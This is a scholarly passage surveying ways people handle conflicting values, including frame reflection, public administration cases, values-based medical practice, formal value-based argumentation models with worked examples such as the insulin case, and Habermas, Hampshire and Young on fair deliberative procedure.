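Their example of a compromise comes from Rene Almeling's research on the American trade in eggs and sperm. People came to regard sperm donation as a way for men to earn money and egg donation as a gift from one woman to another. This helped make a once unthinkable trade acceptable, even though people had not agreed on whether the market was the right standard for judging it. Because the compromise depends on describing men and women differently, anyone who thinks this rests on a stereotype has a reason to reopen the question.

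In the second truce, transcendence, people develop a new standard that includes the old ones. Companies that adopt integrated reporting, for instance, publish their financial results and their social and environmental effects in a single account of what the firm is worth. Koen van Bommel found that investors and accountants could take over such reports for their own purposes. Reinecke and colleagues admit that transcendence is more often an ideal than a result. A new standard such as sustainability takes years of argument across a whole society, and no company can negotiate one by itself.

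Antagonism, the third truce, unites people against a standard they all reject. When McDonald's opened a restaurant near the Spanish Steps in Rome, an Italian journalist protested by eating a bowl of traditional pasta nearby, and the Slow Food movement grew out of this protest. Its supporters included environmentalists, small farmers, social justice campaigners and chefs. They might have quarrelled about what good food was for, but they could put that aside because they all disliked industrial food. "Truce" is an odd word for this, since antagonism makes peace only among the allies and tends to sharpen their conflict with everyone else.

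Sometimes people reach none of these. Financial promoters once tried to sell weather derivatives, contracts that pay out when the weather is bad for business, as a response to global warming, but they failed to convince industrial firms that such a market served a common interest. The parties fell back on what Boltanski and Thévenot call private arrangements, which suit those who make them and give outsiders no reason to approve. Such an arrangement may be enough for two firms with a contract, but it is much less suitable for a town or a hospital, where people who took no part in making it have to live with the result.

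### Schön and Rein on reflecting on frames

The American scholars Donald Schön and Martin Rein hoped people could do more than suspend a conflict. In *Frame Reflection* (1994), they distinguish disagreements, which people can settle by examining the facts, from controversies, in which the parties use different "frames" to decide which facts matter. A frame is a way of describing a situation that makes one response seem natural.

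Schön had earlier given the example of poor city districts in the United States. In the 1950s many planners described these districts as blighted, as if diseased, so demolition and redesign looked like a cure. Later writers described the same kind of streets as natural communities whose residents depended on neighbours they had known for years, which made demolition look harmful. More data about the buildings would not have settled the disagreement, because each side could fit the data into its own story.

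Schön and Rein thought people could learn to notice their own frames while working on a practical problem. Someone proposes a policy, and the results or her opponents' reactions surprise her. She then asks what she had taken for granted and tries to see the situation as her opponents do. If they do the same, the two sides may redesign the policy together. Schön described such a change in the treatment of squatter settlements in poor countries. Some officials saw the settlements as a blight to clear away, and others saw them as homes that poor people had made for themselves. In sites-and-services programmes, governments supplied plots, water and roads, and the residents built the houses.

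Frame reflection is similar to Gadamer's fusion of horizons, but it starts from a shared task rather than a text. Schön and Rein accepted that nobody can reflect from outside every frame. They also distinguished the frames people use to win arguments from those implicit in what their institutions do, which can be quite different. For example, a housing department may praise community in its brochures but fund only demolition. The method's weak point is motive, because an official whose side is winning has little reason to question its frame, and an opponent who voices doubts about her own frame may find them quoted against her.

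### How public bodies live with conflicting values

Public bodies often have to serve conflicting values for decades without reconciling them. Rein returned to this problem with David Thacher in 2004. They argued that officials sometimes try to balance values, but also make different institutions responsible for different values, emphasise one value and then another, or consult a collection of similar cases. They thought each method can be rational in some institutions, so officials can choose rationally without always treating values as commensurable.

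The separation of values between institutions is called a firewall. For example, many Western governments have a separate department for environmental protection. Its staff know what they are responsible for, and somebody speaks for the environment in every budget round. De Graaf describes the drawbacks in *Value-Based Governance* (2025), a survey of how officials handle value conflicts. Departments concerned with production can carry on as before, neither side learns much from the other, and the conflict returns when both have to deal with the same case. In Australian education, separate arrangements for funding and supervising government and non-government schools made it hard to debate the system as a whole.

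The second method, cycling, is to favour one value for a time and then another. California's laws on severe mental illness are a fairly clear example. In 1967 legislators worried about liberty made it much harder to detain people in hospital. In 2022, after years of complaints that very ill people were living untreated on the streets, their successors allowed courts to order care plans for some people with schizophrenia. Cycling can make sense if an institution cannot attend to everything at once and the people it neglects can complain.

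Policies go badly when nobody listens to the people they affect. In the early 2010s the Dutch tax authority paid benefits first and checked claims afterwards, and a gang exploited this by having people from Bulgaria register at Dutch addresses and make false claims. After a public outcry, politicians passed a stricter law. From 2014, parents who made any mistake in a childcare benefit claim could have to repay the whole amount, with no exception for hardship. Between 2013 and 2019 the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many owed tens of thousands of euros. An automated system singled out a disproportionate number of people from immigrant families. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

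De Graaf attributes the scandal to bias, meaning that one value, preventing fraud, crowded out the others. The scandal also shows how a shift from one value to another can stall. In 2014 an official sent their team leader files on families for whom the policy had had "painful outcomes". The team leader consulted lawyers, who replied that everything complied with the law.

Officials might have spotted the injustice sooner if they had compared individual cases. This third method is casuistry, which Jonsen and Toulmin had defended in medical ethics. Thacher and Rein give the example of police officers, who have to stop criminals without using too much violence. No formula gives the right amount of force, but an officer can compare a situation with earlier ones in which colleagues did well or badly. This keeps all the relevant values in view and adds to the stock of cases. De Graaf notes that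 the person deciding also needs to put in a lot of time and care.

Case-by-case judgement can be prejudiced too. In the early 1960s a committee in Seattle chose which patients with kidney failure would get one of the few places on dialysis. Its members, most of whom were not doctors, had no fixed criteria and considered factors such as income, occupation and churchgoing. Critics complained that they favoured people much like themselves. Comparing each patient with previous ones would not have corrected this, because the same preferences had shaped the earlier choices.

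Rutgers (2019), in *The Rationalities of Public Values*, doubts that incommensurability matters much in everyday administration, where officials have to make decisions regardless of philosophical arguments about values. He has a point about many of the conflicts that officials report. In five case studies that de Graaf compares, which included police officers, hospital staff and university teachers, the most frequent conflict was between efficiency and effectiveness. Efficiency always serves some other goal, so such a dispute may be about how far a budget will stretch rather than about basic values. Hospitals regularly face what Rutgers considers the deeper problem, which arises over subjects such as abortion and euthanasia, where people's religious or political outlooks differ.

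### Values-based practice

Clinicians have their own method for balancing values case by case, called values-based practice. The psychiatrist and philosopher Bill Fulford and his colleagues developed it in mental health care and later extended it to other kinds of medicine. In *Values-Based Practice* (2023), Handa and Fulford use "values" to mean anything that matters to the people concerned, so a patient's wish to finish a project can count alongside a principle of medical ethics.

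The method starts from mutual respect for differences of value. Because the respect has to be mutual, it excludes racism and other discriminatory values. The rest is a ten-element process meant to help people decide without prescribing what they should decide.

| Part of the process | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Four clinical skills | Noticing values, finding out about them, reasoning about them and communicating well |
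| Two features of the service | Care centred on the particular patient, and a team drawn from several professions |
| Three principles linking values and evidence | Every decision rests on both ("two feet"); people notice values mainly when they conflict ("squeaky wheel"); scientific advances create new choices and so new conflicts ("science-driven") |
| Partnership | Making decisions by dissensus |

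The mixed team is meant to bring a range of values as well as technical skills. In earlier research on such teams, Fulford and his colleagues found that the range of unspoken values among staff matched the range among patients. A team with several professions is therefore more likely to include somebody who understands what a given patient cares about.

Trainers introduce the method with a forced-choice exercise. Participants imagine having the early symptoms of a disease that may kill them. Treatment A guarantees a period of remission but no cure. Treatment B offers an even chance of a cure or death. Each participant writes down the shortest remission for which they would choose A, and their reasons.

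Decision theory gives one way to describe the question. Let *u* be how good an outcome is for a particular person, with death at 0 and a cure at 1. Treatment B is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ on average. A person who cares only about that average will answer with the remission length *t* at which *u(t)* = ½. Everybody has the same evidence, but their answers differ widely because *u* differs from person to person. Zoe Barber, who later helped develop the training, chose twenty years because she was about to marry and wanted children. Her partner chose eighteen months, the time he needed to finish his doctorate. She was shocked to have misjudged him so badly, and wondered how well she could know what mattered to a patient she had met five minutes earlier.

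The exercise is good evidence that clinicians should ask instead of guessing, but it is less informative about incommensurable frameworks. Barber understood her partner's answer as soon as he explained it, so they shared a vocabulary. The question is also based on the assumption that each person can compare the two treatments on a scale of their own. That assumption may be too simple, since participants find it easy to say what most people would choose but surprisingly hard to say what they would choose themselves.

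### Dissensus on the ward

In dissensus, a team keep all their conflicting values and balance them differently from case to case. Many teams would instead try to agree which value should come first. Suppose a ward's staff accept that safety and independence both matter. An elderly man who has fallen several times wants to go home, where he has lived alone for forty years, and he accepts the risk. The team give more weight to independence and arrange for someone to visit him daily. The next patient runs a similar risk but is terrified of falling again, so they give more weight to safety and help her find a place in a care home. The staff have not ranked either value above the other, and those who worry most about safety can raise it again with the next patient.

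Dissensus operates within a framework of values that people set locally. This framework resembles a normative meta-consensus because it specifies which values count without ranking them. A British government programme produced such a framework for mental health assessment in 2008 by consulting professionals, patients and carers. One of the three "keys" they agreed on was that an assessment should build on a person's strengths and hopes as well as identify their needs.

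The method is open to abuse if a team can defend any decision by saying that it balanced the values differently this time. In the example, the team can point to a relevant difference in the patients' attitudes to the risk. If the team had sent only one patient home without being able to name such a difference, the other could fairly complain.

### The case of Natalie

Handa and Fulford begin with the story of Natalie, which is based on real events with identifying details changed. Natalie lived in the company of angels. She sang and danced with them, and this caused no problems for other people. She was regularly admitted to hospital, where doctors prescribed antipsychotic medication, but she refused it because she believed it killed her angels. In her mid-twenties, doctors detained her and gave her long-acting medication without her consent. She later died by suicide.

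The people who cared for Natalie acted within the law and believed they were helping her, but Handa and Fulford think they failed to take seriously what mattered most to her. In a sense, their vocabulary also lacked a value, because a clinician who can only call an angel a "symptom" can record that it has gone but not that the patient has lost anything. Handa and Fulford draw no general rule from the story. Many people who hear voices want to be rid of them, and the balance would have been different if Natalie's angels had told her to hurt someone.

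They claim that listening to her values could have prevented her death. A short account of one life cannot establish that, and suicide rarely has a single cause. The account also leaves out what her doctors feared would happen without treatment. But one can doubt the claim about prevention and still think that her doctors should have asked what the angels meant to her and counted losing them as a harm of the medication.

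### Is every value as good as any other?

The philosopher Tim Thornton is sympathetic to much of values-based practice, but in 2011 he warned against its most radical idea, that a right process can replace a right outcome. A team could follow every step, listen courteously and still make a terrible decision. Fulford and his colleagues compare their method with evidence-based medicine, which also offers a process instead of ready-made answers. But researchers can check whether patients who receive a recommended treatment recover. There is no comparable check for a decision about values if a good process is all that makes it right.

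Kingma and Banner connected the approach with relativism in 2014. If values are whatever matters to people, and nobody may rank one person's values above another's, it is hard to see why a racist's values should not count as well. Handa and Fulford answer that mutual respect rules them out. That limit is reasonable, but it makes the method depend on a moral commitment that some people reject. It is also less clear in other cases, such as when a father expects to decide about his adult daughter's treatment, as is customary in their family. Staff could respect the custom as a difference of values or reject it because care should centre on the patient. Their response then depends largely on who wrote the local framework.

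In *Shared Decision-Making and Relational Moral Agency*, Bergqvist (2023) keeps the emphasis on listening without accepting relativism by separating taking up a perspective from deciding what has value. In her view, values could not exist without creatures who have perspectives, but those perspectives can be mistaken. A doctor can learn to see the angels as Natalie saw them, as beloved company, and still ask whether refusing all medication was good for her. Natalie could likewise have asked whether the doctor was right to prioritise controlling her symptoms.

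Nir Ben-Moshe, by contrast, holds that doctor and patient construct the right decision through their discussion. On his view, a discussion that goes as it should cannot reach the wrong answer, whereas Bergqvist thinks it can. She also denies that the doctor could check the answer from a neutral standpoint, and borrows Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to repair their ship while it is afloat. People can, however, bring in others who will notice what they have missed. She takes this point from Longino and applies it to psychiatric research, where patients have often had less power and credibility than professionals.

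Bergqvist's distinction answers the charge of relativism, since listening to someone does not commit the listener to agreeing. It is a weaker reply to Thornton. Bergqvist says she believes that people can be wrong about values, but does not argue for this in the paper, and a team that accepts it still has to work out whose perspective is mistaken. That is especially hard with anorexia, where a patient may say that losing weight matters more to her than staying alive. Her doctors may believe that this wish comes from her illness, while she may regard it as part of who she is.

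### Evidence of benefit

The best evidence concerns the problem that values-based practice is supposed to solve, which is that people facing the same medical choice want different things, and even those close to them guess wrongly what they want. Some related methods also have good evidence. Researchers have run more than 200 trials of decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that set out patients' options and help them consider what matters to them. A Cochrane review in 2024 found that patients who used these aids knew more about their options and were more likely to make informed choices that matched their values. But decision aids mainly help one person think through a choice, and do little when a patient and doctor want different things.

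Handa and Fulford also point to good evidence for person-centred care that aims at recovery, by which they mean a good quality of life as the patient defines it. A clinic could adopt this broader approach without using dissensus or the rest of the ten-part process. To find out what the process itself adds, researchers would need to compare teams trained in it with similar teams without that training. They would have to measure how often each team used compulsory treatment, how patients fared afterwards, and whether patients who did not get their way felt that staff had listened to them.

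## A formal model of argument between different value orderings

People who rank the same values differently may still have reason to accept some of the same conclusions. A ward team might find that an elderly man who keeps falling should have a daily visitor, whether they put safety or independence first. Computer scientists use a method called value-based argumentation to calculate which conclusions hold under every ranking. The user lists the arguments in a dispute, notes which ones count against which, and works out what each person should accept given how she ranks the values.

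### Arguments and attacks

The method builds on a model by Phan Minh Dung, who ignored the content of arguments and considered only how they conflict. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a list of attacks between them. Roughly, x attacks y if x is a reason not to accept y.

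In Dung's example, two people come from countries at war. The first says her government cannot negotiate because the other government does not recognise it. The second replies that her government does not recognise his either. She answers that his is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal. If the exchange stops there, her last remark defeats his reply, so her original argument stands. Dung sums up the principle with the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best.

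He makes the idea exact with three definitions.

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member.
- A conflict-free set is admissible if it can defend itself, meaning that whenever an argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. It represents a position that someone could coherently hold.

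A dispute may have several preferred extensions if its arguments attack each other in a cycle. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests he was not. Each argument attacks the other, so a person could coherently accept either, and Dung's model gives no reason to choose between them.

A finite set of arguments with no cycles has exactly one preferred extension. In *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) describe a simple way to find it by applying two rules until every argument has a label.

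1. Label an argument IN if every argument that attacks it is OUT. An argument that nothing attacks is therefore IN from the start.
2. Label an argument OUT if some argument that is IN attacks it.

The arguments labelled IN are the ones to accept.

### Letting values decide which attacks succeed

In Dung's model, an attack by an accepted argument always succeeds. This suits questions of fact better than questions about what to do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, imagine that Sarah cannot go on holiday if she buys a new car. Wanting the car is a reason against the holiday, but if she prefers the holiday, she can ignore that reason and keep her old car. A car enthusiast might give up the holiday for the same reason.

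In 2003 Trevor Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, added values to Dung's model. Each argument promotes one value, such as life or property. An audience is anyone who ranks the values in a particular order, an idea he took from the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who stressed that people always address their arguments to somebody. An attack fails when the audience prefers the value of the attacked argument. In symbols, x defeats y for an audience if and only if

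attacks(x, y) and not val(y) > val(x),

where val(x) is the value that x promotes and > is the audience's ranking. If both arguments promote the same value, the attack can always succeed.

To find out what an audience should accept, one deletes the attacks that fail and then labels the arguments as before. This usually breaks any circles of attacks, because a circle containing arguments for different values must include a failed attack by an argument for a lower-ranked value on one for a higher-ranked value. An audience with a complete ranking therefore has exactly one set of arguments to accept, unless all the arguments in some circle promote the same value.

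An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if at least one does. "Objectively" refers only to agreement across rankings, so an objectively acceptable argument may still be bad if the list of arguments omits a good reply to it.

### The insulin case

Bench-Capon's main example comes from the legal scholars Jules Coleman and George Christie. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that was not his fault. Before he falls into a coma, he runs to the house of Carla, another diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The question is whether he was justified and whether he owes her compensation.

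| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A. Hal may take the insulin, because people may use others' property to save their own lives | Life | None |
| B. It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights | Property | A |
| C. If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights | Property | B |
| D. Hal may take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die for being poor | Life | C |

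Coleman's version contains only the first three arguments. Nothing attacks C, so C defeats B and leaves A undefeated on either ranking. Both audiences then agree that Hal may take the insulin and must pay for it. Christie did not want to require payment, so he added D and argued that if a poor man would not have to pay, Hal should not have to either.

If D were added in Dung's model, it would defeat C, leaving B with no accepted attacker, so B would defeat A. Awkwardly, an argument meant to help Hal would then make it wrong for him to take the insulin at all. Labelling the arguments for each audience, starting with D, shows that Bench-Capon's model avoids this.

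| Argument | Life above property | Property above life |
|---|---|---|
| D | IN, because nothing attacks it | IN, because nothing attacks it |
| C | OUT, because D defeats it | IN, because D's attack fails |
| B | IN, because its only attacker is OUT | OUT, because C defeats it |
| A | IN, because B's attack fails | IN, because its only attacker is OUT |

Both audiences accept A and D, which are therefore objectively acceptable, while whether B and C are acceptable depends on how an audience ranks the values. The audiences agree that Hal may take the insulin, but for different reasons. The audience that puts life first thinks his life matters more than Carla's rights, while the one that puts property first thinks that compensation would leave her rights intact. They still disagree about whether he has to pay.

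An audience can accept an argument without acting on it. Those who put life first accept B as well as A, so they can say that Hal did the right thing but in a way wronged Carla. Those who put property first can accept that Hal's poverty is a reason to excuse him from paying but still insist that he pay.

### New arguments and disputed facts

The agreement on A, the argument from saving Hal's life, can disappear when somebody thinks of a new argument. A critic might say that Hal put Carla's own life at risk by using her insulin. This argument, F, promotes life and attacks A. Hal's defenders can reply with C, because Carla will not be in danger if he compensates her properly, so C now attacks F as well as B. But C promotes property, so its attack on F fails for people who put life first, and F defeats A. For people who put property first, C defeats F, so only they still accept A.

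Hal's defenders would do better to point out that Carla has plenty of insulin (G). Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank highest. In his view, people may choose whether to rank life or property higher, but rejecting a fact because they dislike its consequences is wishful thinking. G therefore defeats F on every permitted ranking, and A becomes objectively acceptable again.

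If someone else claims that Carla is short of insulin (H), G and H attack each other. Both promote fact, so no ranking of values can decide between them. People who put life first can then resist A by believing H. Bench-Capon recommends settling such questions before trying to persuade anyone about values, or stating the facts when setting up the problem. This is sensible when someone can check Carla's supply, but less helpful when people disagree about what counts as evidence, as with residents who blame toxic waste for illnesses that epidemiologists cannot confirm.

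### The cost of more values

*k* values can be ranked in *k*! ways, where *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. Two values have 2 rankings, three have 6, five have 120, and ten have 3,628,800.

Kim and colleagues give a small example about a city development project. Arguments *a* and *b* concern sustainability, *c* and *d* economics, and *e* and *f* traffic. The attacks are *f* on *c*, *c* on *d*, *d* on *b*, *b* on *a*, and *a* on both *d* and *e*. Without values, *a*, *d* and *b* attack one another in a circle, and the only preferred extension contains just *f*. Each ranking of the values gives a larger preferred extension.

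| Ranking, highest first | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|
| Sustainability, economics, traffic | *b, c, e, f* |
| Sustainability, traffic, economics | *b, d, e, f* |
| Economics, sustainability, traffic | *b, c, e, f* |
| Economics, traffic, sustainability | *b, c, e, f* |
| Traffic, sustainability, economics | *b, d, e, f* |
| Traffic, economics, sustainability | *a, d, e, f* |

Every audience can accept both traffic arguments, including those that care least about traffic. Argument *a* is about sustainability, but the only audience that can accept it ranks traffic first, economics second and sustainability last. Other audiences accept *b*, which defeats *a*.

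The calculation for a single audience is quick, since the time needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of attacks. Checking every possible audience is much harder. Paul Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed ranking, but no known method finds a suitable ranking quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Deciding whether an argument is objectively acceptable is similarly hard, because one has to show that no ranking leads to its rejection.

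Dunne conjectured that the problem would become easy if no more than two arguments shared a value. Kim and colleagues proved that it stays just as hard. It does become easy if the arguments also fall into two groups with no attacks inside either group, but real disputes may not have this structure.

Bench-Capon thinks the difficulty seldom matters in practice, because many disputes involve only two or three values. The participants may also reveal their rankings as they talk. If five neighbours have done so, they need only five calculations, however many values they have mentioned. They will learn what they can all accept, though a sixth neighbour with a different ranking might reject it.

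### Whether people argue like this

In *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, Bodanza and Freidin (2023), two researchers in Argentina, tested the model on people. In the first experiment, they gave 64 students a version of the insulin case and asked which values each argument promoted, which of the two values mattered more, which arguments were incompatible, and which ones won the debate. Three further experiments tested ideas from the first.

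Whether participants accepted an argument depended mainly on how much they cared about the value it promoted, and little on which arguments they thought attacked or defeated it. They seldom accepted an argument on every ranking of the values, and tended to accept only those that promoted values they held. So a person who cares most about property may well reject A, even though her own ranking commits her to it once she accepts C.

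Bodanza and Freidin do not think this refutes the model as a guide to good reasoning, since people often reason badly. But it does suggest that a mediator cannot announce that an argument is objectively acceptable and expect everyone to agree. She would have to take the property owner through the step about compensation.

Participants also often thought that an argument promoted several values to different degrees, whereas Bench-Capon gives each argument one. Bodanza and Freidin suggest a variation in which the strength of an argument X is

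strength(X) = Σ v(X) × importance(v),

where v(X) is how far X promotes the value v, and the sum covers all the values. An attack then fails only if the attacked argument is stronger. This may describe people's judgements better, but it also requires each person to measure all her values on one scale. Bench-Capon's original model only asks her to put them in order.

### A hypothetical negotiation

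Some designers of household robots want to use formal argument to decide between people. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) bases its proposal on the moral theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is permissible if one can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People must object on their own behalf, and for reasons that would apply to anyone in their position. They cannot add their objections together, so many small objections do not outweigh a serious one.

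The proposal uses ASPIC+, a system for constructing arguments from premises and rules. Because the arguments have an internal structure, a person can attack a premise, a conclusion, or the use of a rule in a particular case. The robot uses these arguments to simulate a negotiation among the people its action would affect.

In the worked example, the robot knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it has to decide whether to tell another person, perhaps the smoker's partner. For each person, a weight measures how strongly the information bears on each value. A reason enters the negotiation only if its weight is at least 2.

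| Value | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The partner's privacy reason falls below the threshold for entering the argument. The smoker's autonomy reason passes it, but under the rules only the person who would receive the information can argue from autonomy. The smoker therefore objects only that the information is private and that she has not consented to its disclosure. The partner replies that he could make better choices if he knew. The smoker's argument has a weight of 3 and the partner's has a weight of 2, so the smoker's argument wins and the robot keeps the secret. If both weights had been 3, each argument would have defeated the other and the robot would have reached no verdict.

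Marcos-Vidal and colleagues adapted this use of weights and thresholds from Wallner, Wyner and Zurek's *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*. The method in that paper is to work out separately what each person would accept, then look for what all of them accept. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues think that requiring everyone's acceptance is often too cautious. If a self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched, the car's owner might object to swerving, and the method might then support neither action.

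Their alternative gives clearer verdicts because it compares one person's objection directly with another's. But the comparison requires a common scale. A smoker's 3 for privacy must be greater than a partner's 2 for autonomy in the same sense that it would be greater than a 2 for privacy. People who think privacy and autonomy lack a common measure have no reason to accept that, and even those who do accept it may doubt that two people use the numbers in the same way.

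Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their system gives a single verdict, whereas real negotiators challenge each other and revise their positions. It judges one action at a time, so it would miss the cumulative effect of a robot keeping many small secrets. They have not shown exactly how a higher weight corresponds to a reasonable objection in Scanlon's sense. People could also exaggerate their weights, as the partner would if he claimed a 4 for autonomy. The calculations can be very hard in general, though a language model might help by supplying only the arguments a situation needs.

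The system also cannot add values its designers left out. If health is not on the list, the dangers of smoking will never count. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers would usually assign the weights, or the robot would infer them from context. The smoker and her partner might therefore take no part in the negotiation that decides between them.

### What the parties must already share

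Bench-Capon assumes that the parties agree on which arguments to consider and which of them attack which. He also assumes that everyone accepts all the values as worth promoting, which amounts to a normative meta-consensus. His model therefore applies to people who differ only in how they rank the values.

The model also requires people to rank the values. Under Bench-Capon's rule, an attack can succeed if the audience has no preference between the two values. A person who thinks life and property are incomparable would therefore get the same result as in Dung's model. She would accept B and D and reject A, even though everyone who ranks the values accepts A. So people who decline to rank the values may reject an objectively acceptable argument. The rankings are also crude, because someone who puts life first must let a slight risk to life outweigh the loss of a house.

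Wallner and colleagues relax Bench-Capon's assumption that everyone shares the same arguments. In their model, people draw on a common pool of statements but leave out those that conflict with their values, so they may construct different arguments. Everyone still has to understand the statements in the pool.

Conceptual incommensurability makes even that difficult. Value-based argumentation might have served the Yavapai better than the Bureau's weighted accounts, because it would not have required a price for the land and someone could have listed Roosevelt's promise as a separate argument. But a planner would still have had to classify "participating with the land" under some value, and might have chosen "property" or "recreation".

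A mistake of this kind can decide the result before any calculation begins. Suppose the family asks the doctor to "do everything" out of loyalty to the dying, but she records the request as an argument from the hope of a cure. The prognosis attacks that argument and, because it counts as fact, defeats it on every permitted ranking. The prognosis would not have attacked an argument from loyalty. The computer could not detect the error, so the family would have to see the list and correct it.

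## Fair procedure, and how to decide when talk does not settle the matter

People who share no standard for judging the result of a discussion can still ask whether the discussion was fair. For example, a family can correct a doctor's record of what they said only if somebody shows it to them and has to answer their objection. Philosophers disagree about how much fairness requires. Even a fair discussion may not produce agreement by the time somebody has to open the sluice or switch off the machine. The parties then need a closure rule, which is a way to reach a decision when discussion has not produced one, such as a vote, a lottery or taking turns.

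### Habermas on the conditions of argument

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) developed discourse ethics, which looks for the basis of morality in what people take for granted whenever they argue. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, starts from Immanuel Kant's test for a moral rule, roughly whether one could want everybody to follow it. Kant thought a person could apply this test alone. Habermas objects that in a society with many outlooks, someone who imagines herself in another's place tends to take her own outlook with her, so everyone concerned has to take part in the test.

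Under Habermas's discourse principle (D), a norm is valid only if everyone it concerns could accept it as a participant in a practical discourse. Accepting a norm means being convinced by reasons, not striking a bargain for one's own advantage. His universalisation principle (U) is a test for moral norms. People should consider the foreseeable consequences and side effects of everybody following the norm, and how these would affect each person's interests and values. The norm is valid if everyone affected could jointly accept those effects without coercion.

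Habermas thinks that people who argue seriously already presuppose four conditions:

1. Nobody who could make a relevant contribution is excluded.
2. Everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute.
3. Participants mean what they say.
4. Nobody is under pressure, so only the better reasons move people to say yes or no.

Suppose villagers who share a river consider a norm that every household gets drinking water before anybody irrigates. The large farmers cannot approve it just because they have wells. They have to ask what it would mean for a smallholder whose crop is dying, in terms she would recognise, and she has to do the same for them. This norm might well pass. A norm that gave the temple's land the first water probably would not, because only the temple's members accept the main reason for it.

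Habermas expects such failures. He distinguishes moral questions, about what is equally in everyone's interest, from ethical questions, about what makes a good life, and he doubts that a modern society will agree on the ethical ones. Many conflicts between value frameworks are at least partly ethical in this sense, so his principles may settle who can speak about a sacred site but not what should happen to it.

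Habermas claims that (D) is neutral because people in every culture argue and have no substitute for it. Critics object that this is circular, since equal participation is already a liberal value. He answers that his four conditions are rules of argument, not moral duties, so letting someone speak in a debate does not commit anyone to treating her as an equal outside it.

That reply creates a new difficulty. Under (U), each person's interests count equally, which is a substantial moral demand. If the four conditions have no moral content, it is hard to see how he can derive that demand from them. A patriarch could argue sincerely with the other elders, follow all the rules among them, and deny that he owes arguments to anybody else.

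Erman (2007), in *Conflict and Universal Moral Theory*, defends discourse ethics but thinks Habermas should give up the idea of an impartiality that belongs to no particular person. In her view, conflicts take shape as people give each other reasons. People do not arrive with finished doctrines for an impartial procedure to sort, and they often find the same conflict within themselves. This fits the bedside conversation well, during which both the doctor and the daughter learned what they disagreed about.

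### Hampshire on hearing both sides

The English philosopher Stuart Hampshire wanted a minimum standard that even opponents of liberalism would recognise. Hampshire (1996) argues in *Justice Is Conflict* that ideas about who deserves what will always differ, because people have different memories, loyalties and imaginations. He thinks one requirement of fair procedure, hearing the other side, is the same everywhere. Lawyers call it *audi alteram partem*.

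Hampshire says that almost every society needs a way to judge rival claims, a council to discuss choices such as war or peace, and a form of inquiry after a disaster. Each process involves weighing opposing arguments and is unjust if one side gets no hearing. Fair procedure also requires an institution with recognised rules, whose details depend on local history. Even a duel has rules that give both sides an equal chance. He remarks that people have always felt a difference between dying in a duel, as Pushkin did, and dying in a tavern brawl, as Christopher Marlowe did.

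Hampshire asks less of people than Habermas does, since he does not require them to seek agreement or weigh everyone's interests equally. They can respect a process even if they detest its outcome. Hampshire, a socialist, expected to go on fighting conservatives over the distribution of wealth, and he wanted them to have the same access to parliament and the courts as his own side.

Hampshire's hardest case is an opponent whose outlook has no place for fair procedure. He replies that even this person weighs pros and cons in his own mind, a habit he learned from public argument, so he already accepts the principle of hearing both sides. The inference looks too quick, because a general may think carefully about the enemy's likely objections to his plan without owing the enemy a hearing.

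Abramovich (2019), in *Conflict or Avoiding Evil*, finds a more negative justification for fair procedure in Hampshire's work, based on avoiding evil. Hampshire lists massacre, starvation, torture and tyranny as evils that people in every culture recognise, and argument is the main alternative to settling conflicts by force. This gives most groups a reason to hear their opponents, whatever they think of equality. The reason is much weaker for a group that expects to win by force with few losses, or one that fears damnation more than war.

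Hearing both sides also guarantees very little. The planners of the Orme Dam heard the Yavapai's objections, but their model could not account for a broken promise. The principle does not specify how many sides there are. If a village elder speaks for his community, somebody has to decide whether the women of the village count as a separate side.

### Whose way of speaking counts

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that a procedure can let everyone in and still be unfair. As Chambers (2007) describes in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, Young's *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) distinguishes external exclusion, where people are missing from the discussion, from internal exclusion, where they are present but others give their words less weight, often because they don't speak in the expected manner.

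Many philosophers of the Enlightenment thought serious debate should be free of rhetoric. Young made three objections. First, calm speech is often a rhetorical choice too, and it can make a self-interested claim look impartial. Second, the people dismissed as too emotional mostly belong to less powerful groups. Third, rhetoric can help people understand each other, because a good speaker pays attention to what her particular audience needs and cares about.

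Young recommended greeting, rhetoric and storytelling alongside argument. Greeting includes the courtesies people use to acknowledge those they hope to persuade. The Yavapai teenager who told Espeland "You don't sell your mother" used a metaphor to give a reason. An official who asked her for a number instead would have internally excluded her, even if he listened patiently.

In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of the same book, Young also criticises the view that citizens should set aside their particular loyalties and look for what they have in common. If the temple members must talk only about the good of the whole village, they can hardly explain what the water means to them.

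Chambers defends deliberation by replying that having good reasons is different from speaking in a particular style, so Young's criticism improves the theory without refuting it. That seems right, but a demagogue also greets people warmly and tells moving stories. Young's own limit was that speakers should aim to cooperate and solve a shared problem. In practice, listeners need to be able to question a story as they would an argument. A smallholder's account of a lost harvest may reveal a harm that nobody had noticed, but it does not show how common such losses are.

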